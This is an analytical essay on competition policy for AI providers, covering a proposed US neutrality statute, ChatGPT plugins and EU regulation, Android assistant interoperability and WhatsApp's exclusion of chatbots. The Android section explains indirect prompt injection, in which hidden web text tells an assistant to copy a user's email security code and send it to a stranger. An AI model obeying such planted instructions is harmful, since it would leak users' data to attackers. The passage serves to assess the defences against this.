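Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule and provide a draft statute. Under the rule, a model provider could not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, limits on use, reliability or the versions it offers them. They took the wording from the 1934 law that governed American telephone companies. The rule would cover the provider's own products and any company it has invested in. A provider could still charge more for faster service if it offered everyone the same tiers.

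The draft would also bar providers from charging customers for switching models or using several, favouring their own affiliates when computing power is short, or using private business information from an app to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress because they expect a Federal Trade Commission rule to end up in court and voluntary promises to have little effect.

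Under their proposal, a provider could refuse to serve companies that are under a foreign adversary's control or on federal sanctions and security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want to let providers act against fraud, misuse and security threats, but the draft doesn't quite do this. It says that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious activity or respond to security incidents. Presumably they meant that nothing in the law prevents a provider from doing so. Congress would need to change a few words to fix this, because a provider unsure of the exception might hesitate to suspend a dangerous account.

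The words "similarly situated" would cause more trouble. Ramzanali and Rajan say that their rule would have barred Anthropic from restricting Windsurf. Anthropic would have answered that a tool about to join OpenAI was in a different position from other tools. The draft doesn't specify whether a customer's owner matters. OpenAI would have made the same argument about a customer whose new owner had a record of broken contracts. OpenAI's argument seems stronger because it concerns what the owner did. A court would have to settle such questions one at a time, which the Supreme Court warned judges against in *Trinko*.

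When computing power runs short, a provider under this rule would also have to ration its own coding tool and its rivals' tools alike. That is fair to the rivals, but it could discourage the provider from building more capacity, since competitors would share the benefit. The draft also covers every company that offers a foundation model in the United States, while the EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to the largest platforms. A start-up with one model and ten customers would have to comply even though it has no power to abuse.

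Brookings supports the rule, although it thinks cutting off a competing developer might not work in today's market. When it published in March, developers could choose between equally capable models from three American companies, and Chinese open-weight models were another option. Cursor's experience in August supports this view. Brookings also warns that the three American companies now sell applications and so might all enforce their exclusions at once, which none of the episodes has tested.

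### Telling a safety decision from a commercial one

Any neutrality rule must let providers cut off dangerous customers quickly. If someone uses a coding tool to break into a hospital's network, the model provider may be the first to notice. Ideally it would block that person without affecting the tool's other users. Anthropic's block on xAI shows that it can be this precise, at least when it can identify its customer's customer. Ramzanali and Rajan call that block an abuse of a gatekeeper's role, but the ability to block so precisely is valuable for safety.

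Anthropic didn't claim that Windsurf endangered anyone, and its complaint against OpenAI concerned competition. OpenAI came closest to a safety argument in the Cursor case. It said that it normally relies on custom contracts to provide "safety at scale" with large partners, and that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra. This explains only part of its conduct. OpenAI served Cursor's existing users for another 76 days and let them carry on with their own accounts, which it would not have done if it believed they were dangerous. Withholding the stronger model while continuing to supply the older ones makes more sense as a precaution.

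Four requirements would make the two kinds of decision easier to tell apart.

A provider should state in advance what conduct will lead it to cut off a customer. An outsider can check whether a customer used the provider's outputs to train a model without permission, but a ground like "might be bought by OpenAI" describes who the customer is rather than its conduct. Providers could publish the categories of prohibited conduct and keep their detection methods secret, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a suspension will stay just below that threshold.

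How much notice a provider gives before cutting off a customer should depend on the danger of waiting. During an attack, a provider should be able to close an account within minutes and explain why afterwards. In a contract dispute or a change of ownership, it should give months of notice, because a tool maker needs that long to move to another model. A provider that claims an emergency should have to show a harm that would have happened during the notice period.

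A customer that is cut off could appeal to a reviewer outside the company. The reviewer could see confidential evidence that the provider won't give the customer, and would have to decide within a couple of weeks, because a start-up may not survive a two-year appeal. Access should stay suspended during the appeal if the provider alleges serious danger, and continue if it alleges only a breach of commercial terms.

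A regulator could use a provider's records to check whether it treats competitors and other customers equally. Suppose a provider finds 200 accounts that broke the same security rule, and 20 of them belong to competitors. It closes 18 of the competitors' accounts (90 per cent) but only 9 of the other 180 (5 per cent). The competitors' breaches might have been worse, but the provider should have to explain the gap. The comparison should include the provider's own products, since its coding tool can help a criminal as much as a rival's can.

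The Vanderbilt draft would require a provider to publish its policies on refusing service, but it doesn't include a notice period or an appeal. Adding them would also protect customers who aren't competitors, such as a security researcher whose legitimate work looks like an attack.

These procedures create a safety risk, because criminals would appeal too and some providers would keep a suspicious account open rather than defend a suspension. A law could reduce that risk by protecting a provider from damages if it acted in good faith on evidence it had recorded at the time, even if the reviewer later restored the account.

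### Rivals testing each other's models

Model providers are among the few organisations with the staff and computing power to test a competitor's model thoroughly, and they can test a closed model only through the competitor's API. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, OpenAI lost the access it had been using to compare models, including on safety.

The damage in that case seems to have been small. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluation, and later that month the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. But the testing now depended on permission. A laboratory that finds an embarrassing flaw in a rival's model has to consider whether it will lose access if it publishes the finding, and without access it can't check whether the rival fixed the flaw.

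Safety testing is also hard to separate from product development. Suppose OpenAI sends Claude 5,000 dangerous requests and counts how many Claude refuses. From the result, the public learns something about Claude's safety, and OpenAI learns how strict its own model has to be to match Claude. Under a clause as broad as Anthropic's, both uses could count as building a competing product.

Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers usually takes far more requests than a safety test does, so the number of requests can help a provider tell the two apart. A provider could give competitors a separate testing account with a cap on requests, a ban on training with the answers and a right to publish the findings. It could then close a rival's ordinary account over a commercial dispute and leave the testing account open. The right to publish would also need protection from the provider, which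 could otherwise close a laboratory's testing account for reporting what it found.

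## ChatGPT as a platform

A shop that sells through ChatGPT depends on OpenAI for its customers, unlike Cursor, which bought a model from OpenAI but found its own customers. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Early in the year OpenAI had counted 900 million users and 50 million subscribers. Over the same period, OpenAI gave outside businesses ways to reach these users through apps, purchases and adverts.

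### How an outside business gets into the chat

OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT at its 2025 developer conference. On 17 December 2025 it let any developer submit one and opened a directory of apps for users (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). In July 2026 it merged apps into a wider category called plugins, which ChatGPT shares with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. By September it was offering developers what its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) calls "new native experiences" inside ChatGPT.

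Suppose someone who has installed a supermarket's plugin asks ChatGPT to plan a vegetarian dinner for six. ChatGPT selects the plugin as relevant based on its description, or the user calls it by name. ChatGPT then sends the supermarket's server a short request, such as a list of ingredients and a delivery day. The server returns products and prices, ChatGPT displays them in the conversation, and the user follows a link to the supermarket's website to pay.

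This arrangement meets both of Hagiu and Wright's conditions for a platform. The supermarket sets its own prices and sells directly to the customer, and it has invested in a plugin for ChatGPT. The investment is modest because plugins connect to outside servers through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard that other assistants also support. Anthropic's Claude has a similar directory, so the supermarket can reuse most of its work there.

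Multi-homing therefore takes developers little extra effort. But if most of the supermarket's customers use only ChatGPT, being on Claude won't help it reach them. OpenAI said in early 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, but this figure doesn't measure how many people use both.

### OpenAI's rules for plugins

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers who want a plugin in the directory to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and give OpenAI a working demo account. The plugin must suit users as young as 13, and OpenAI can remove it later if it breaks the rules.

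Reviewing a plugin is harder than reviewing an iPhone app, because much of a plugin can run on the developer's own server, where the developer can change it after approval. To partly address this, OpenAI requires developers to list every action the model can take as a separate tool and label whether it changes or deletes anything. It also bans general-purpose tools that could carry out actions its reviewers never saw. The labels help ChatGPT decide when to ask the user before acting, but OpenAI still can't see what the server does with the information it receives.

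OpenAI's data rules bar plugins from asking for passwords, card numbers, government identity numbers or protected health information, and from requesting or reconstructing the whole conversation. These rules protect users, but they also leave OpenAI as the only company that knows everything the customer said before choosing a product and which other shops came up. A supermarket therefore learns much less about customers who use its plugin than about people who browse its own website.

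Developers also may not write descriptions that push the model to choose their plugin over others. This rule helps security and honest developers, because without it the directory would fill with hidden instructions to the model. But it does not restrict how OpenAI itself promotes plugins, and OpenAI decides what users see. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the directory has categories such as "Popular", and some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge. ChatGPT can also suggest a plugin during a conversation, although the software vendor Alpic had not seen this work when it wrote about the July change.

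ChatGPT's app suggestions could matter more than its app directory, since few people browse a directory during a conversation. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was experimenting with choosing suggestions based on signals such as the conversation's context, users' preferences and app usage. Ranking by usage favours apps that are already popular, so a better app from a new firm might rarely appear. If ChatGPT doesn't suggest a developer's app, the developer also can't tell whether the app was worse or OpenAI preferred a partner.

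Two other rules protect OpenAI's own business. A plugin should do something ChatGPT doesn't already do by itself, so whenever OpenAI adds a feature, it has a new reason to reject plugins that offer the same thing. Plugins also may not carry adverts, which leaves OpenAI as the only seller of advertising in ChatGPT.

The commercial rules are in one respect stricter than Apple's, which allowed apps to sell subscriptions and took 30 per cent. Plugins may sell only physical goods, normally through a link to the seller's own site. The maker of a meditation app could let existing subscribers use their accounts inside ChatGPT, but could not sell subscriptions there or link to a page selling them.

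### Who pays

About 11 in 12 ChatGPT users pay nothing, as the theory of two-sided platforms predicts for the group whose presence is worth most to the other side. Revenue comes from subscribers, advertisers and, to a small extent, sellers. The guidelines mention no commission on purchases that users complete on a seller's own site. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a payment service inside the chat, with a small fee for merchants and none for buyers. It is still a trial limited to selected marketplaces.

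Advertising has grown much faster. It began in early 2026 and passed an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks. It reached $1 billion in less than 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. One billion dollars a year is about 90 cents for each of roughly 1.1 billion free users.

Suppose a free user costs $5 a year to serve, and one free user in 50 becomes a subscriber each year and brings in $100 of profit, or $2 per free user. With another 90 cents from advertising, OpenAI would lose $2.10 a year on each free user. Charging a small fee would drive many of them away, and OpenAI would lose the advertising revenue and future subscriptions they bring. To break even, it would have to raise advertising revenue to $3 per free user, more than three times the present level, or find another way to charge the businesses that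 want to reach these users.

These costs are invented, but the pressure on the business side is real. One of OpenAI's rules would also make a commission easier to introduce. Plugins may not charge ChatGPT users more than the same service costs elsewhere, apart from temporary discounts on other platforms. If OpenAI began taking 10 per cent of each sale, the supermarket could not add 10 per cent for ChatGPT customers alone. It would have to absorb the fee or raise prices for everyone, including people who never use ChatGPT. Card networks gained the same advantage by forbidding shops to charge card users extra.

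### The EU classifies ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of "very large online search engines". Services on the list have extra duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online services. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

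| When the figure dates from | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Disclosed in October 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the earliest two figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest. ChatGPT search had reached more than two and a half times the threshold by October 2025, and the Commission took about ten months to act on that undisputed figure.

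Deciding whether ChatGPT is legally a search engine took more thought. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access, that it fit this definition (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). One objection is that ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) urged the Commission to look at what the service does for its users. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers queries "including by searching the web" (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI accepted the classification for ChatGPT search (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*).

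The other available category was "very large online platform", which covers social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, points out that this label could have helped OpenAI. Platform law shields companies from liability for content their users post, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's material. The Commission didn't give this as a reason in its announcement, but avoiding that implication was wise. Some parts of ChatGPT do resemble a platform, such as the plugin directory, which publishes other companies' products much as an app store does.

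### What the designation covers

It is unclear how far the designation reaches beyond search. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the answer should fall under the DSA, but a follow-up conversation about whom to vote for may not, although misinformation could do more damage there.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that part of this gap could be closed because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and from "related systems", which could include the chat function. They add that a model's training and design affect which sources it selects and cites, so a proper assessment of search would have to examine the model anyway. The Commission says it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which doesn't settle whether they are right. However, the designation names ChatGPT and not the underlying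 model, so these duties don't apply to another company's chatbot that runs on the same model through the API, even if it gives the same dangerous answer.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, four months after the Commission notified it. (The summary in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, but the Commission's announcement gives January.) It must then assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and to users' mental health, and damage to elections and public security. An outside auditor must check its compliance at least once a year. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of its adverts and, where it recommends content, offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue.

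The duty to give researchers data could matter most for outside oversight. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study these risks and whether OpenAI's precautions work. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data. On a social network that includes millions of posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so researchers will have to rely mainly on vetted access. Regulators will also have to protect the privacy of these conversations, which can reveal more about a person than search queries do.

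These duties concern harm to users and the public, and don't require OpenAI to rank plugins fairly or let developers sell subscriptions. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the law meant to preserve competition, and OpenAI is not designated under it. TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* blurs this distinction by describing the new duties as rules "designed to preserve competition".

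### The competition law that doesn't yet apply

The European Commission published its review of the DMA in April 2026, after a separate consultation on AI that opened in August 2025. In the review, the Commission added no category for AI and sorted respondents' views into three groups.

Many respondents thought the existing law could deal with most of the problems if the Commission enforced it firmly. They pointed to the duties to open operating systems to rival AI services and to share search data, and many also wanted the large cloud services designated.

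Many wanted to change the law. Some proposed a new category of core platform service for generative AI, covering both models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that explicitly included AI services. Publishers wanted the ban on self-preferencing to mention AI. Others proposed extending the data-sharing duty to chat histories and model parameters.

A smaller group, including gatekeepers and companies connected to them, urged caution, arguing that competition in AI was strong and the services were too new to regulate. They have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but the leading AI company has changed more than once since 2023, which gives their argument some support.

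The Commission said AI deserved "special vigilance" but put off deciding on new rules until it had learned from investigations already under way. It could still designate some AI services as virtual assistants, or open a market investigation into a new category. The DMA already applies to AI inside the products it covers. Microsoft, for example, has let users assign the Copilot key on their keyboards to another company's assistant. The law therefore restrains the AI of companies that were gatekeepers before, but not ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant.

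### For and against designating ChatGPT

The best argument for acting now is that OpenAI is writing its rules while businesses are still joining its platform. Apple's ban on steering users to purchases outside the App Store became hard to remove because an industry had grown up around it. Almost nobody's income depends yet on OpenAI's ban on links to subscription pages, which would probably break the DMA's steering rule if the plugin directory were a designated service.

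OpenAI would also struggle to argue that ChatGPT falls outside the DMA's existing categories. Under the July 2026 order on Google's search data, a chatbot can receive the data if it meets the DMA's definition of a search engine. A company that claims the data on that basis can hardly deny that its chatbot is a search engine when that status brings duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", although they expect a heavier test. The plugins strengthen the case for classifying ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, which the DMA describes as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services. The DMA may therefore not need a new category for generative AI.

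The case against designating ChatGPT as a gatekeeper is that few businesses seem to depend on it for customers so far. Its advertising revenue is a tiny fraction of Alphabet's. ChatGPT is also among the strongest challengers to Google Search, and new duties could slow it while the EU is trying to help Google's rivals. Designation makes most sense if users would stay with ChatGPT even when its suggestions got worse, and nobody outside OpenAI has good evidence on whether they would.

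Some of the proposed duties would create risks. Sharing a model's parameters would let recipients run it where OpenAI could not watch for misuse. Sharing chat histories could expose private details such as medical worries and family quarrels, and the EU already had trouble making ordinary search queries safe to share. A rule against unfair ranking carries neither risk, so the case for designating ChatGPT as a gatekeeper should not depend on whether parameters or chat histories should be shared.

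The DMA presumes that a position is entrenched only after three financial years above 45 million monthly users. ChatGPT search was far below that in 2024. Half a year at 120 million is enough to put its 2025 average above the threshold, and 2026 is also safely above it. That makes 2027 the third year, so the presumption could first apply in 2028, with duties starting six months after designation. If the Commission counted all ChatGPT users, not only those who use search, the three years might end sooner.

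Several respondents wanted a shorter qualifying period for fast-growing services such as AI. The Commission declined, partly because it can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation, as it did with Apple for the iPad's operating system in 2024. It can also place lighter duties on a company that is likely to become entrenched soon, a power it has never used. Article 17 of the DMA limits these duties to a short list, which includes the rule on steering but not the ban on self-preferencing. The Commission could therefore soon deal with OpenAI's rules on subscriptions, but it would need a full designation to deal with OpenAI's control over which plugins ChatGPT suggests.

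### Why size brought safety duties first

The DSA's test is whether a service belongs to a listed category and has 45 million users. The DMA's test also covers whether businesses depend on the service and whether its position will last, which takes longer to establish and gives the company more to dispute. The difference is partly reasonable, because a false answer about vaccines can hurt people whether or not they could have used another chatbot, while a supermarket that ChatGPT leaves out of its answers loses little if customers can easily find it elsewhere.

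The DSA's threshold also means that the EU can supervise ChatGPT closely because so many people use it. If the 185.6 million Europeans who use ChatGPT search were split evenly among five services, each would have about 37 million, which is below the threshold. None would need a yearly audit or have to give vetted researchers access to its data, though their users would face much the same risks.

Supervision of this kind does little to help users who want to leave ChatGPT or businesses that can't afford to leave it. The DSA allows the Commission to fine OpenAI for handling a risk badly. The threat of losing customers would push OpenAI to act faster, but that threat weakens as plugins, saved conversations and habit make ChatGPT harder to give up. The audits and researcher access may still produce useful evidence. If researchers found that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested OpenAI's partners over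 better alternatives, the Commission would have grounds to open an investigation under the DMA without waiting until 2028.

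## Rival assistants on Android and WhatsApp

OpenAI decides which companies' plugins appear in ChatGPT, but it doesn't control the phones people use ChatGPT on. Google decides what rival assistants can do on Android phones, and it has its own assistant, Gemini. Meta is in the same position on WhatsApp, where it offers Meta AI. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission ordered both companies to give rival assistants better access. Google replied that this would endanger phone users, and the Commission gave Google a role in deciding which rivals are safe.

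### What Gemini could do that its rivals could not

Android normally keeps each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data or operating them. Suppose someone runs out of olive oil while cooking. With Gemini, she can say "Hey Google" while the phone's screen is off, ask for her usual brand, and let Gemini order it by opening the supermarket's app in the background. If she prefers ChatGPT, she has to pick up the phone and open ChatGPT to ask it anything, then place the order in the supermarket's app herself.

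Article 6(7) of the DMA requires the owner of a designated operating system to give other companies free and effective access to the features its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying what this means for AI assistants on Android, which about 60 per cent of European mobile users have. Its binding decision of 16 July covers 11 features, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups.

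| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Starting the assistant | Wake word | Start when the user says a set phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
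| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen, location and other signals to offer help unasked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that an app makes available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app in the background as a person would | Yes |
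| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as screen brightness | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use Google's small Gemini Nano models on the same terms as Google | No |
| Resources | The assistant's own models | Install and run them on the phone as Google does | No |
| Resources | Running in the background | Keep working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

The models in the last group run on the phone instead of a server, so they respond faster, work offline and can keep private data on the device.

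Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts 12 features, while the Commission counts 11. The commentary starts from the 13 features in the Commission's April draft and removes proactive suggestions, which the final decision no longer lists separately. (An assistant can still make such suggestions through context-aware intelligence.) The Commission also treats access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as part of structured integration. Both lists cover the same features.

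### What Google must build, and by when

Google must include the features in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The April draft set deadlines in early 2027. Google's duty under Article 6(7) began in March 2024, so rivals will have waited almost three and a half years for most of the features.

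Access must be free and extend to Android phones made by other companies. Google may not make it hard to reach through awkward settings or limit it to the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it as soon as Google's own services do. An assistant still needs the user's consent before using any of these features.

Phone makers are still free to preinstall one assistant, make it the default and charge for the position. Such payments helped Google keep its lead in search. A rival could therefore match everything Gemini does and still struggle to reach people who never change their settings.

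*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the April draft "a substantive and well-targeted intervention". The draft lacked the part of the final decision that critics have since attacked most.

### How an assistant becomes "qualified"

Google may limit five of the features, marked "yes" in the table, to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer points out that these are nearly the same features a rival most needs, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. A rival that fails certification could still respond to its own wake word, but it couldn't order groceries for the user.

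Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, consult on them, and publish final terms by 1 May. From that day it must accept applications and decide each one within four weeks. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Google can't add commercial conditions and must apply the criteria without discriminating. Companies can apply to outside bodies, called trusted certification authorities, instead of to Google.

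Under the conditions, the assistant must reason well enough to act on what a user wants and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks that arise when software acts for people instead of only answering them. Its maker must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's behavior could cause users severe and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't set a standard for that evidence, and that Google both collects and judges it. Play Protect, Google's malware scanner for Android, has wrongly blocked harmless apps before.

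### Google's warnings

Google's strongest argument concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read. If the cook asks her assistant to find a recipe, a web page could contain invisible text telling the assistant to open her email, copy the latest security code and send it to a stranger. An assistant with screen automation can reach her email, unlike a chatbot confined to its sandbox, and it may obey the page because it can't reliably distinguish her instructions from the attacker's.

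In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, published in August, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) describe what they consider the remaining loopholes. Their strongest complaint is about ambient data, which is not a restricted feature. They warn that any app, checked or not, could gain continuous access to the microphone and screen, which spyware makers want. The Commission answers that rivals get this access under the same consent and awareness rules as Google. But consent protects people poorly if an app asks for it under a false pretence. It is also odd that an assistant needs a certificate to dim the screen but not to listen through the microphone.

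The two executives also say that Google must offer users a way around certification, which would let someone give screen automation to an unchecked app. Scammers already talk people into installing harmful software, and could talk them through this bypass too. The federal judge in the Epic case found that Apple's control over app distribution helped mainly against that kind of deception. But without any bypass, a certifier's mistake would leave a user unable to use the assistant she had chosen. A one-day delay before the permission took effect would hinder a scammer on the phone far more than it would hinder her.

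Kleidermacher and Liderman add that an outside authority could certify an assistant "without any oversight by Google". Wolters Kluwer interprets the decision in nearly the opposite way, saying that Google approves the authorities, can revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Both accounts can be true if Google has no say in whether an authority grants a particular certificate but can withdraw it later. Google also wants the final decision on each applicant.

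Much of the other evidence in their post is weaker. The scam figures cover phishing emails, deepfakes and fraudulent calls, but none measures attacks through a phone assistant. Twelve outside experts signed the post, but they endorsed only Google's call for more consultation with cybersecurity specialists. At least four work for companies that test or certify products, and such companies could gain business from a strict scheme.

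Apple (2026) also objected to the draft, warning that assistants waiting for a wake word could record people by accident and that the draft could conflict with EU cybersecurity law. Apple competes with Google in phones and would not normally defend Android, but Article 6(7) binds Apple too, so a strict reading of it for Google could later weaken Apple's control of the iPhone.

Prompt injection is a real risk regardless of these interests. But Gemini also reads web pages and emails, and an attacker can hide text in them to target any company's assistant. The risk supports testing every assistant that has these powers, including Google's.

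### A rival as the judge

The word "adequately" gives Google a lot of discretion. Suppose 2 million people use an assistant and each encounters one page or message with hidden instructions a month. If the assistant follows one in 200 of those instructions, attackers succeed 10,000 times a month. If it follows one in 2,000, they succeed 1,000 times. Google could reasonably set the limit at one in 1,000. But if Gemini followed one in 500, that limit would exclude some rivals safer than Gemini, and nobody outside Google would know.

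The easiest protection would be to make Gemini take the same test, and to have an outside laboratory run it and publish every assistant's result. Makers would also need to repeat the test after major updates, because a new model may be easier to hijack than the one it replaces. An appeal body that Google did not appoint would help with suspensions, since a mistaken one moves customers from the rival to Google.

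Wolters Kluwer also questions whether the Commission will be able to tell if Google complies. It borrows a distinction from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz between police patrols, in which officials look for violations themselves, and fire alarms, in which outsiders notice a problem and alert officials. The April draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of its regular progress reports. The final decision requires this automatically only for the last report on each feature, and the Commission has to request publishable versions of the others. The decision also replaces several requirements to provide access through a documented interface with requirements that rivals get the same result. A developer can test a documented interface and complain if it fails, but showing that a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini takes many more experiments, which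 the Commission may have to run.

Access could also depend on a public standard instead of Google's decision. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from a network of free-market think tanks, proposes giving any app ordinary access but, for deep access, requiring certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital parts. That would remove much of the conflict of interest. But standards for AI agents are at an early stage. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the European baseline for securing AI systems dates only from December 2025 and doesn't deal with the particular risks of agents, so certification might not yet be much evidence of protection against prompt injection.

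Google has challenged the EU's orders at the General Court in Luxembourg, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026). A challenge doesn't in itself suspend the deadlines.

### The stricter decision on Apple

In March 2025 the Commission had taken a much stricter approach when it applied the same article to Apple, in a decision about devices that connect to iPhones, such as smartwatches and headphones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper can't decide for itself which third parties may benefit, because assessing each one individually would bring back the case-by-case inquiry that the EU's legislators had rejected.

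Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system. In the Apple decision, the Commission read "integrity" narrowly, noting that legislators had considered adding cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications and decided against it. It also said a gatekeeper can't refuse a company merely for lack of trust, since trust is subjective and outsiders can't verify it. The conditions for Android assistants depend partly on trust, for example when access depends on whether a developer keeps up with new threats.

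Compliance with the Apple decision was also easier to check. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* observes that the Apple decision set figures for the speed and delay of a direct Wi-Fi connection between devices, while the Android draft described the parts of the wake-word system without comparable measures. However, the performance of an AI system is harder to quantify than that of a Wi-Fi link.

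Wolters Kluwer offers two explanations for the change. The Commission may think that checks by a gatekeeper will do no harm, which the commentary considers unlikely, or it may think that AI agents are more dangerous than headphones. The second explanation is persuasive, because a hijacked agent could empty a user's bank account and hijacked headphones couldn't. That danger justifies a check, but it doesn't explain why Google should choose who does the checking. The best argument against letting Google choose is the Commission's own reasoning about Apple.

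Apple has so far failed to overturn the article that imposes the interoperability duty. It argued that the duty was unlawful when it challenged its designation as a gatekeeper. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court ruled that argument inadmissible, so it did not decide whether the duty is lawful.

### Why Meta closed WhatsApp to chatbots

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which an airline might use to answer passengers' questions. AI companies used it too, so people could add ChatGPT, Perplexity or a smaller assistant such as Luzia as a contact and message it like any other.

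On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's API, effective 15 January 2026. After that, Meta AI was the only such assistant on WhatsApp. A business could still use AI for customer support, as long as the AI wasn't the main thing it offered.

Meta's reasons had little to do with safety. According to ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, Meta said that the interface exists for businesses to talk to their customers, and that supporting chatbots would take substantial resources. ICLE is a research centre wary of early intervention in AI markets. The resource concern is plausible, since people send a chatbot far more messages than they send an airline. It could justify a limit on volume or a charge that covers the cost, but it doesn't explain why a small assistant with a few thousand users had to leave.

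A rival assistant on WhatsApp also poses much less danger than one on Android. It receives the messages a user sends it but can't operate her other apps. Privacy still matters, because people tell chatbots intimate things, but they would tell ChatGPT the same things in its own app.

### From the Italian case to the EU order

Italy's competition authority had already been investigating Meta since July 2025 over Meta AI, which Meta had built into WhatsApp's search bar and users could not remove. The authority suspected Meta of tying, or using people's need for WhatsApp to give them its assistant too. It added the October terms to the case and ordered Meta to suspend them while it investigated. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that the measures would also stop Meta from making its own assistant more prominent at rivals' expense. Brazil's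 competition authority opened a parallel inquiry.

The Commission opened its own case in December 2025. In March 2026, after the Commission sent Meta its objections, Meta let the rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. In April the Commission extended its case to cover Italy, and the Italian authority closed its own case in June because it no longer had jurisdiction, as Radiocor's *Meta* reported.

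The Commission decided that the fee amounted to another ban. Its announcement did not include a calculation, but a simple example suggests how even a modest fee could have that effect. Suppose Meta charged 5 cents for each answer and a user asked 100 questions a month. The assistant's maker would owe Meta $60 a year for that user, while OpenAI earns about 90 cents a year in advertising from each free user of ChatGPT. Meta AI would not face the charge.

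On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before October 2025. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports the Commission's provisional findings that WhatsApp has probably been dominant since at least January 2023 and that Meta had refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

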